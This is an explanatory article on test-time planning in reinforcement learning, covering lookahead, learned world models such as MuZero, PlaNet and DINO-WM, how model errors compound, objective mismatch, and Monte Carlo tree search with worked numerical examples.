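# Test-time planning in reinforcement learning: searching a learned model when acting

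## What planning at decision time means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Everything the agent acts on is its environment, such as a chessboard and an opponent, a video game, or a robot arm and the table in front of it. Once trained, an agent can pass its observations through a neural network and take the action the network outputs. It can also try several actions in a model of the environment and compare the predicted results before acting. Researchers call this decision-time planning, or test-time planning, because it happens while the trained agent is in use.

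### The parts of the problem

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the agent is in a state, a description of its situation complete enough to predict what can happen next, and it picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a number that scores the step. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end of the game. A walking robot might receive a small reward at every step for forward speed.

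The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards, in which later rewards count for less. A discount γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) writes it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T is the transition function that gives the next state, R is the reward function, and γ is the discount.

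Three more terms describe parts of the agent. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A value function estimates the return from a state onwards, so it can give a chess position a high value long before any reward arrives. A model predicts what follows from a state and an action, so the agent can use it in place of T and R without acting in the real environment.

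### One step of lookahead

Suppose an agent with a discount of 0.9 stands at a fork, and its trained policy prefers to go left. The model predicts that going left earns a reward of 0 and leads to a state with value 5. Going right earns 2 and leads to a state with value 4. One-step lookahead adds each predicted reward to the discounted value of the state behind it:

- left: 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5
- right: 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6

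The search picks the right-hand action, overriding the policy. The policy's preference for left had some basis, since the left-hand state is the better one to be in, but it didn't account for the reward collected on the way to the right-hand state.

The correction is only as reliable as the predicted reward and state value behind it. Going right remains the better action as long as its true reward is above 0.9 or, if the predicted reward is correct, the state it leads to is worth more than about 2.8. If the model predicts a reward of 2 where the environment gives 0.5, going right is worth only 4.1, and the search has replaced the better action with the worse one.

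A deeper search applies the same calculation to longer sequences, adding the discounted rewards along k predicted steps to γᵏ times the value of the state where the prediction stops. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 in that final value shifts the total by 0.9 after one step but by only 0.35 after ten, so the agent depends less on its value function as the search gets deeper. It also depends more on its model, because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction and errors can accumulate. Deeper searches take more computation too. Two actions per step already give 1,024 different ten-step sequences, and most games and robots offer far more than two actions.

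### Planning now or planning beforehand

In background planning, an agent uses its model during training to improve a policy or value function on imagined experience, then acts without any search. The classic example is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. After every real step, a Dyna agent makes several extra updates on transitions drawn from its model. A more recent example is DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined trajectories. According to Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, it achieved strong results on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

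Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish decision-time from background planning by what happens to the results. A decision-time planner rolls the model forward from the current state, outputs one action and usually discards the value estimates it computed. A background planner keeps improving a stored estimate that covers many states, including ones the agent may not meet for a long time. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), decision-time planning is attractive because an agent with an accurate model can quickly adapt its behaviour toward the optimum.

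In the classical, table-based versions that Alver and Precup analysed, decision-time planning generally did worse than background planning. It made one round of improvement on a fixed policy, while background planning kept improving its policy until it had solved the model completely. The modern versions, which combine neural networks with some search, did as well as background planning or better. Alver and Precup attribute this partly to search at test time, which can still improve on the policy learned in training.

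The two categories also overlap. Many agents search during training, teach a network to imitate the search, and search again when deployed. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the term decision-time planning to networks that have no explicit model and may plan internally. The usual definition is narrower and requires the agent to query a model.

Developers train an agent once, whereas search uses computation at every decision for as long as the agent runs. AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, does both. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips to generate practice games and another 64 to train the network. In matches, the finished program ran on one machine with four TPUs and searched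 for a minute per move. Moving computation from training to deployment means training less and searching more at each move. How much extra search is needed to make up for less training varies from task to task.

A chess player in a tournament can spend a minute planning a move, but a robot about to drop a cup has to act much sooner. One way to avoid this delay is to use the learned model only during training. *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (2026), on navigation among pedestrians, uses two world models (another name for learned models) to score candidate movements during training, then removes them, so the deployed policy chooses in a single step. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps the model and accepts the delay. Its robot policy takes 180 milliseconds to produce a chunk of four actions, and a planning cycle adds 108 milliseconds. This raises the time per action from 45 to 72 milliseconds, which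 slows the robot from about 22 control steps per second to about 14 whenever planning is active. Since each trial ended after 30 seconds, planning also left the robot with fewer actions in which to complete the task.

### Known rules and learned models

In board games such as chess, a program doesn't need to learn a model because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. The program can therefore look many moves ahead and work out exactly where each sequence leads. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the human world champion in 1997, relied on this, as did successors such as the chess program Stockfish. They scored positions with formulas that experts had written by hand, and they searched with alpha-beta, a method that examines a large tree of moves and skips branches that provably cannot affect the result.

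Go programs took longer to become strong because, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist managed to write down good rules of thumb for the game. Progress came from Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible move sequences one path at a time and favours the promising branches. With this method, Go programs improved from weak amateur play in 2005 to master level a decade later. AlphaGo then combined it with neural networks and beat one of the world's best players in 2016. AlphaZero used no human knowledge of the game except the rules. Its single network, trained only on games against itself, supplies both a first guess at good moves (the policy prior) and a value for each position. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, although it examined 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish examined 70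 million. AlphaZero could examine roughly a thousandth as many positions because its network made the search more selective.

Outside games, the agent is not given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) give this as the reason planning had not been directly applicable to robotics and industrial control, because the successful planners all needed the rules or an accurate simulator. The alternative is to train a network to predict what happens next and search using its predictions.

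For years this worked only on small problems. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) note that most of the efforts they survey, from 2011 onwards, assumed direct access to the underlying state. Those that learned from images had managed tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Prediction errors accumulated from step to step, and networks made confident predictions about situations unlike anything in their training data. The paper's agent, PlaNet, learned a model from images and searched in its latent state, a compact internal summary of the image. It replanned at every step and used no policy network or value function. It solved six simulated control tasks, several involving contact, with on average 200 times less interaction than A3C, an agent that learns without a model.

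A year later, MuZero combined the two lines of work by searching a learned model with a tree search like AlphaZero's. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari games. For physical control, TD-MPC2 uses a planner with a policy prior and a value function. It plans a short sequence of actions, executes only the first and plans again, a scheme known as model predictive control. Hansen and colleagues tested it on 104 simulated tasks with one set of training settings.

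### Actions and dynamics

AlphaZero and TD-MPC2 differ in the origin of their models and in the type of action they choose. AlphaZero chooses discrete actions, while TD-MPC2 chooses continuous ones. A discrete action comes from a finite list, such as the legal moves in a chess position or the buttons of a game controller. A continuous action is a set of real numbers, such as the torque at each joint of a robot.

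| Agent | Model | Actions | Learned guidance for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | exact rules | discrete | policy prior and value function |
| PlaNet (2018) | learned | continuous | predicted rewards only |
| MuZero (2019) | learned | discrete | policy prior and value function |
| TD-MPC2 (2023) | learned | continuous | policy prior and value function |

A tree search can give each discrete action its own branch, but continuous actions are too numerous to list. Dividing each component of an action into a few discrete settings becomes impractical as the number of components grows. The largest action in the TD-MPC2 tasks has 39 components, and allowing only three settings for each would give about 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations for a single step.

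The environment's dynamics, or how states follow from actions, also matter. Dynamics are smooth if a small change in the state or action always produces a correspondingly small change in the result, without jumps or kinks. They are discontinuous if an arbitrarily small change can produce a large one, usually because of contact between objects. For example, a ball falling at 2 metres per second travels about 2 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. If it starts slightly more than 2 centimetres above the floor, it is still falling at about 2 metres per second after that time. If it starts slightly lower, it has bounced and is moving up at, say, 1.6 metres per second.

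A standard neural network cannot reproduce that jump. It is built from additions, multiplications and simple continuous functions, so its output varies continuously with its input. A network that predicts the right velocities on both sides of the jump must therefore also predict every velocity in between somewhere near 2 centimetres, including zero, which would mean a ball at rest in mid-air. This never happens. The network's derivative can be computed almost everywhere, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the physical system. That is convenient for planners that improve an action by following derivatives, but it can also mislead them.

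This problem appeared in an experiment in *ContactNets* (2020), where an ordinary network fitted to a toy system with ground contact learned a smooth curve that lacked important features of the real one. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) varied only the stiffness of a simulated contact and found that greater stiffness sharply degraded training and generalisation. They seriously questioned the use of simulators with softer contacts than real, rigid robots as test environments. Chess is also full of abrupt changes, since moving a rook one square can turn a win into a loss, but a program that has the rules computes each change exactly.

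### Do the gains carry over?

The case for searching at deployment relies heavily on results from games. Hafner and colleagues cite the Go results as a sign that planning could improve performance simply by using a larger search budget. The central question is whether this holds in physical control, where the model is learned and imperfect, actions are continuous, contact changes the dynamics abruptly, and each action must be chosen in a fraction of a second.

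Even in games, searching at decision time may add little. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that extra search helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go, and that the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, a simulation being one pass through the search tree. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched off MuZero's search after training on eight tasks. The median score was still 90.3%, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the full agent 100%. Only two tasks benefited strongly from search at test time: Go on a small board and Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing up a simulated two-link pendulum. Whether search helps may therefore not depend simply on whether the task is a game or a physics problem.

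Whether planning at decision time helps real robots is still an open question. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, judges it by whether it improves decisions quickly enough to affect what the robot is doing. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) tests whether extra computation on top of a robot's world model improves control, and also reports a fault in a widely used simulator. The simulator silently corrupted some of its images, more often when the agent used more computation per decision, which can distort comparisons between searching and acting directly.

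## What the learned model predicts

A planner can compare possible futures only by what its model predicts. If the model predicts rewards, the planner can search for the actions with the highest total predicted reward. If it predicts a description of a future camera image, the planner can search for actions that lead to a user-supplied image. Learned models differ mainly in what they are trained to predict, which may be observations, rewards and values, image features, or actions together with their consequences.

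### Observations

PlaNet learns to predict camera images and rewards. Its latent state has a deterministic part h, which carries information from step to step, and a random part s, which covers what the past does not settle. Hafner and colleagues write the model as four equations, in which a is the action, o the image, r the reward, and ~ means "drawn from":

- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- sₜ ~ p(sₜ | hₜ)
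- oₜ ~ p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ)
- rₜ ~ p(rₜ | hₜ, sₜ)

The random part lets the model represent more than one future for each action sequence, and the deterministic part helps it retain information over several steps.

During training, an encoder estimates s from each new image. One part of the loss measures how well the model reconstructs the image and reward from the latent state. Another penalises the difference between the encoder's estimate and the s predicted before the image arrived, which trains the model to predict future states. When planning, PlaNet rolls h and s forward and adds up the predicted rewards. It doesn't generate images, so it is fast enough to evaluate thousands of action sequences at every step.

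The images still matter because they provide a detailed training signal even when rewards are rare, and they let a model learn before anyone has chosen a task. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which first learns to predict compressed video frames of the game Minecraft and only afterwards learns to predict rewards for particular tasks. It then trains a policy inside the model, so it is a background planner. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

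Schrittwieser and colleagues object that models built to reconstruct observations, such as images, use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant to the task.

### Reward, value and policy

MuZero drops the images from its training targets. Its model consists of three functions, trained together:

- representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

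In MuZero, the representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f returns a policy p and a value v for any hidden state. A search calls h once, then calls g and f for every simulated step.

To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its start, and feeds in the actions that the agent actually took. It does this for K = 5 steps and compares each prediction with a target:

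loss = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to K. The functions lʳ, lᵛ and lᵖ measure the errors in reward, value and policy, and the last term discourages large network weights θ. The reward target u is the reward the agent received. The policy target π comes from the tree search that MuZero ran at that point in the game. The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the sum of the next few discounted rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state that follows.

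The aim of this loss is value equivalence, which means that any sequence of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in the environment. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the environment's real state, so two Atari screens with different backgrounds can share a hidden state if they lead to the same rewards.

MuZero's model is not trained to reconstruct the board, which saves capacity but ties the model to one task. A planner can use the model to find the move with the best predicted result. It cannot recover what the board will look like, and it cannot switch to a new goal without further training, because the hidden state may lack the information the new goal depends on.

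### Image features

A third target lies between pixels and rewards. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, start from DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of images. It turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. DINO-WM keeps this encoder frozen and trains a second network, the predictor, to output the features of the next image from recent features and actions:

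loss = ‖ predictor(zₜ₋ₕ, …, zₜ; aₜ₋ₕ, …, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ ‖², where zₜ = encoder(oₜ)

Here h is the number of earlier steps that the predictor receives. The training data are recorded movements without rewards. An optional decoder turns features back into pictures so that people can inspect the predictions, but planning doesn't need it. When Zhou and colleagues also trained the predictor on the decoder's loss, planning got worse.

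Since the model doesn't predict reward, the user specifies the task with an image of the desired result. The planner encodes this goal image as z_g and searches for actions that minimise ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖², the squared distance between the goal's features and those predicted for the last step T. This lets the same model be used for many goals. But a task such as "run as fast as possible" has no single goal image, so it needs an added reward model.

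Freezing the encoder also prevents collapse, a failure in which an encoder that changes during training maps every image to the same vector, so the predictor achieves a loss of zero without having learned anything. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the encoder together with the predictor and prevents collapse by adding a second term to the loss. This term projects the feature vectors onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve along each one, so identical vectors would receive a large penalty. The model has only 15 million parameters and represents an image with about 200 times fewer vectors than DINO-WM, which makes planning up to 48 times faster.

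### Actions, future images and values together

In robotics, many recent systems use one network both to choose actions and to predict their results. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls these world-action models and describes two main designs. One generates future images and actions together from past observations and a written instruction. The other generates a video of the task going well, then infers which actions would produce it.

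Neither design automatically supports a search. When the network generates an action and a future together, the future predicts the result of that action only. To compare that action with an alternative, a planner needs a prediction conditioned on the alternative, which Lu and colleagues list separately as forward dynamics.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) trains a video model by varying which parts of each example the model receives. In half of the examples, it receives only the current state and must predict an action, the future state and that state's value. In a quarter, it also receives the action, so it acts as a world model. In the rest, it receives everything except the value, which it must predict. The trained model can propose several actions, predict the result of each and score them. Human demonstrations alone were not enough to train it for this, because they mostly show successes and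 give little evidence of where a bad action leads. The training data therefore also includes recordings of the robot's own attempts, including its failures.

Other systems in this family don't predict the future when deployed. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, includes models that predict future images only as an extra task during training. Much of the benefit may come from this training. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that in experiments with a model called FastWAM, the main gains came from learning from video during training rather than from imagining the future at test time.

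### How errors compound

Errors accumulate over a plan because each prediction is the input to the next. Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by 1.2. The error is 0.01 after one step, 0.01 × 1.2 + 0.01 = 0.022 after two, about 0.07 after five and about 1.9 after twenty. The multiplier makes most of the difference:

| Existing error multiplied by | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
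|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1.87 |

Halving the error added at each step would halve every number in the table, but with a multiplier of 1.2, the error after twenty steps would still be above 0.9.

The multiplier measures how much the model's output changes when its input changes, and its largest possible value is the model's Lipschitz constant, K. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a bound on the resulting value error that is finite only if γK is below 1, where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.9 and K = 1.2, the product is 1.08, so the bound gives no guarantee. The bound covers the worst case, and a real model may do much better in most states, though the earlier example of a ball about to bounce is close to the worst case.

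One remedy is to train on longer predictions. Hafner and colleagues point out that perfect one-step predictions would also give perfect long ones, but that a network of limited capacity may have to sacrifice some accuracy on one to improve the other. They devised an additional loss for predictions at every distance up to the planning horizon. It helped several of their model designs, though the final version of PlaNet did not need it. Dreamer 4 instead adds slight noise to past frames when it generates the next one, so that small flaws in its own output matter less.

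Model predictive control also limits the effect of prediction errors, because each new plan starts from a fresh observation, but the choice of the first action still depends on predictions many steps ahead.

Errors also grow when a plan reaches states unlike those in the training data. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) note in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that developers usually train such models on expert behaviour, whereas a planner tries action sequences that no expert would choose. These sequences can lead to unfamiliar states, where each new error is larger to begin with.

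### What MuZero's model learns

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured both effects. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the same actions earned in the real environment.

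MuZero's model made almost exact short predictions for the agent's own behaviour, but the error grew steadily with prediction length, even within the five or ten steps that the training loss covered. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered its data.

He and colleagues next evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This limits what a search can discover, since a better policy often involves actions that the current one rarely takes. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors in evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later.

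In the last experiment, He and colleagues made the search rely on the model alone. They removed the policy prior, so the search treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior restored, searching did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

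The policy prior in MuZero thus makes the search selective and also keeps it among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. The complete agents, with their value networks, still did substantially better with search than without it throughout training. The experiment covers only three deterministic environments, and He and colleagues caution against extending the result to models with additional training losses.

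### Lower error, worse control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that making a model more accurate does not always improve the planner that uses it. They called this problem objective mismatch. Training maximises the likelihood that the model assigns to the observed next states, while the planner maximises reward, and improving one need not improve the other.

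"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compared the accuracy of 1,000 models for Cart Pole and 2,400 for Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with the reward each earned when used for planning. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when it was measured over the full range of states. In a further test, the researchers took a Cart Pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner do badly. The reward fell to 98, while the model's likelihood on the validation data rose slightly.

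A standard training loss averages over recorded data, while a planner acts on the single plan that looks best. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the loss from poor planning depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the candidate plans. Lowering the average prediction error is neither necessary nor sufficient to reduce that gap. A model that was accurate everywhere would keep the gap small, but *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that no model of limited capacity can achieve this. One bad prediction among thousands of good ones can lead to a poor plan, because the search tends to find it. This is called model exploitation.

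In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested how a model's errors affect planning in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers describing the state are relevant to the task, including the positions of the agent and the key. The other six describe distractions, such as a randomly moving object. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose errors affected only the distractions, and 37% of the time with the one whose errors fell mainly on the relevant numbers. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers.

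That supports training on what matters, as MuZero does, but what matters depends on the task. In a second version of the grid world, a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two goals was safe, and the ranking of the models reversed. A model that had learned to ignore the colour would not have helped there. Wang and colleagues also knew in advance which numbers mattered. When they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model instead, the result was negative.

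Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to training examples near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it required knowing that trajectory beforehand. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many other remedies that followed and still describes the best way to learn a model as unresolved.

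The problem affects the choice of when to stop training. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained a PlaNet-like model on 872 Lunar Lander episodes flown by people and tested a planner on 100 saved versions of it. The planner's average return rose to +153 and then collapsed, while the model's error on held-out data kept falling. Five of eight training runs with identical code collapsed in this way. Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 statistics computed from the models and recorded data, but none reliably predicted which runs would fail. An earlier version of their paper proposed such a predictor based on a single run, and they withdrew the claim after testing more runs.

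The same eight random seeds produced no collapse on Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm moves to a target. In Lunar Lander, much of the return depends on rare events at the end of an episode. A crash subtracts 100 points, but the models predicted a loss of only 7 to 10 for a crash 25 steps ahead. Models from the successful runs made the same error, so it doesn't explain the collapse. It does show that a model can score well on average and still be badly wrong about the moment of contact with the ground.

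## Tree search in games

MuZero chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The root of the tree is the current position, each branch is an action, and every other node is a latent state that the model predicts. MuZero runs 800 simulations (passes from the root to a new node) per move in board games and 50 per decision in Atari. The tree therefore covers only a tiny share of the possible futures, so the search needs a rule for choosing which branch to explore next.

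### One simulation

For each action a in a state s, the tree stores the visit count N(s, a), the average value Q(s, a) of the simulations that took the action, and the action's probability P(s, a) under the policy prior. Bista divides a simulation into four phases: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

Selection starts at the root. The search takes the action with the highest score, moves to the state behind it, and repeats this until it reaches an action it has not tried before. The score comes from the pUCT rule:

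score(a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) × [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions in s. The first term is higher for actions that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus that is larger for actions with a high prior probability and shrinks as the search tries an action more often. Schrittwieser and colleagues set c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652. With these values, the logarithm adds only about 0.04 to c₁ after 800 total visits, so the bonus is close to 1.25 × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the action).

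Suppose a state has three actions and the search has visited them ten times in all:

| Action | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The search tries the second action next, although the prior gives the first action twice the probability.

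When selection reaches an untried action, the search expands the tree by calling the dynamics function once and adding the predicted state as a node. The prediction function then evaluates the node, and its policy output becomes the prior for the node's actions. Each simulation therefore needs only one call to each function, however deep the path is.

In the backup phase, the search returns along the path and updates the statistics of every action on it. For each action, the simulation's result G is the discounted sum of the rewards predicted from that action on, plus the discounted value of the new node. The action's mean value Q becomes (N × Q + G) / (N + 1), and its visit count N rises by one. If the simulation through the second action in the table returns 0.30, that action's mean falls from 0.55 to 0.47. The three scores become about 0.81, 0.78 and 0.41, so the next simulation takes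 the first action.

The rule works only if values and bonuses are similar in size. In board games the values stay within a fixed range, but a single Atari game can yield hundreds of thousands of points. MuZero therefore rescales the values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far.

### From visit counts to a move

After the last simulation, MuZero picks a move according to how often the search visited each action at the root:

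probability of a = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours the most visited action. If three actions have 7, 2 and 1 visits, their probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.25, the first action's probability is more than 99%. In Atari, MuZero lowers T from 1 to 0.25 during training, so it explores less as it improves.

Visit counts are a safer guide than mean values for choosing an action. An action can have a high mean after one lucky simulation, but it collects many visits only if its value stays high over repeated simulations. The counts also provide the policy target in MuZero's training loss.

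AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game to find the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it can consider illegal moves or play on after the game has ended. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) describes an example from Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In one branch of the tree, Black had already won, but the search continued until White also had five in a row. The extra row didn't change the predicted value. On average, the value predictions remained accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of a game, which explains why such branches do little harm.

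### What more thinking time buys

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go with searches that took about 0.1 seconds. They then gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move and compared it with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero's performance even in these much longer searches. This is striking because its model was trained to predict only five steps ahead, while Guei and colleagues report that a search of 400 simulations in Go on a small board already has an average depth of about 15.

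MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier agent, R2D2, which learns without a model, reached 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, and a search can't guide the agent towards rewards that its model hasn't learned to predict.

Longer searches improved MuZero's play much less in Atari than in Go. The gains in Atari ended at around 100 simulations, and the average score fell slightly in the largest searches. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network.

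Schrittwieser and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. The model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go, or the policy may have already learned most of what the search could add. For a deployed agent, extra simulations only waste time if the policy has already learned what they would find, but a larger search could make the agent worse if the model is inaccurate.

In Ms. Pacman, search still beat the raw policy at every stage of training, so the policy had not learned everything that search could find. The advantage was much larger in Go and also persisted. Search also helped with learning, as Ms. Pacman agents improved faster when trained with more simulations per decision. Even an agent trained with only six, fewer than the game's eight actions, learned to play well.

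### When larger searches hurt

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero on five games and tested each agent with different numbers of simulations. More simulations led to stronger play in 9×9 Go and Gomoku. They made no difference in Pong, where the agent already achieved close to the best possible score. In Ms. Pacman and Breakout, performance dropped once the number of simulations reached the thousands. Errors in the model or its values are the more likely cause of this drop, because a policy that has already learned what the search would find might explain a plateau but not a decline.

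To see what the models had learned, Guei and colleagues added a decoder that turns latent states back into images. In the board games, the decoded positions were mostly correct for several predicted steps and became blurred after about 20. In Atari, small moving objects such as ghosts were blurred from the start, and the ball in Breakout was missing. The latent state may still represent the ball, because the ball covers only a few pixels and omitting it adds little to the decoder's error. The agent also scored about 359 points in Breakout, which depends on hitting the ball.

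Since individual predictions get worse with depth, it needs explaining why deep searches help at all. Guei and colleagues point to the averaging in the backup phase. If μ is an action's true value and simulation i returns μ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is an error, the mean after n simulations is

Q = μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

In Go, the average of 15 successive value predictions was much more accurate than the single predictions, because some were too high and others too low. Errors of +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, for example, average to zero. In Pong, averaging did not help because the errors mostly had the same sign, but they stayed within a narrow range. An error that is the same for every action does not change how the actions rank.

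This explanation has a gap, because Guei and colleagues measured the errors along moves that the agents played, whereas a search keeps returning to the branches with the highest predicted values. Those predictions are more likely than others to be overestimates, and averaging overestimates doesn't remove the error.

The agents were also weak by MuZero's standards. The Ms. Pacman agent averaged about 4,500 points, while the original MuZero scored more than 240,000. With a better model, a larger search might do no harm, so the search size at which performance starts to fall is probably specific to these agents.

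### Chance

MuZero's dynamics function returns one next state for each action, which suits chess but not games with dice. In the game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles across a grid, and a new tile appears in a random place after each move. Suppose the tile appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the player earns 1 for sliding towards it and 0 for sliding away. The position before the tile appears is worth 1, because the player will see the tile before responding. A model with a single next state can't represent the two cases separately. If its training data cover both responses equally often in each case, it predicts 0.5 for either response, so the search values the position at 0.5 instead of 1.

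*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* introduced Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step in two. The model first predicts an afterstate, the situation after the player's action but before the random event. It then predicts the probability of each possible outcome of that event. The outcomes are represented by learned codes, so the model needs no built-in description of dice or tiles.

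The search tree also gains a second kind of node, called a chance node. At an ordinary node, the search picks an action with pUCT. At a chance node, it draws an outcome at random from the learned probabilities (Synced, 2022). Over many simulations, likely outcomes receive more visits, so the averages in the backup phase approximate the expected value. The player's later actions can now depend on the outcome.

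Stochastic MuZero matched or beat the best earlier results in 2048 and backgammon, and played Go as well as standard MuZero. The model learned to predict a single outcome in Go, which has no randomness, and a range of outcomes in backgammon, where playing strength increased with the number of simulations. A learned model can therefore support useful search under randomness, at least where the random events have a limited number of outcomes.

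### Longer actions

Atari games run at many frames per second, so a single button press changes little. A search tree that branches at every press uses most of its simulations to look a short way ahead. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lets the search take a sequence of several actions, called an option, in one step.

Considering every possible sequence of actions would make the tree far too wide, so the network proposes at most one option per state, the longest sequence that the agent would follow with a probability above 50%. If the agent favours one action with 80% probability at each step, it would follow three of them with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and four with probability of about 0.41, so the option has three actions. A single call to the dynamics function predicts the state after the whole option and the total reward along the way.

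The search first chooses a single action with pUCT. If the option starts with that action, a second comparison determines whether to take the action alone or the whole sequence. The agent can still react at every step when necessary. It chose single actions more than 60% of the time, and about three quarters of the options it used were repetitions of one action.

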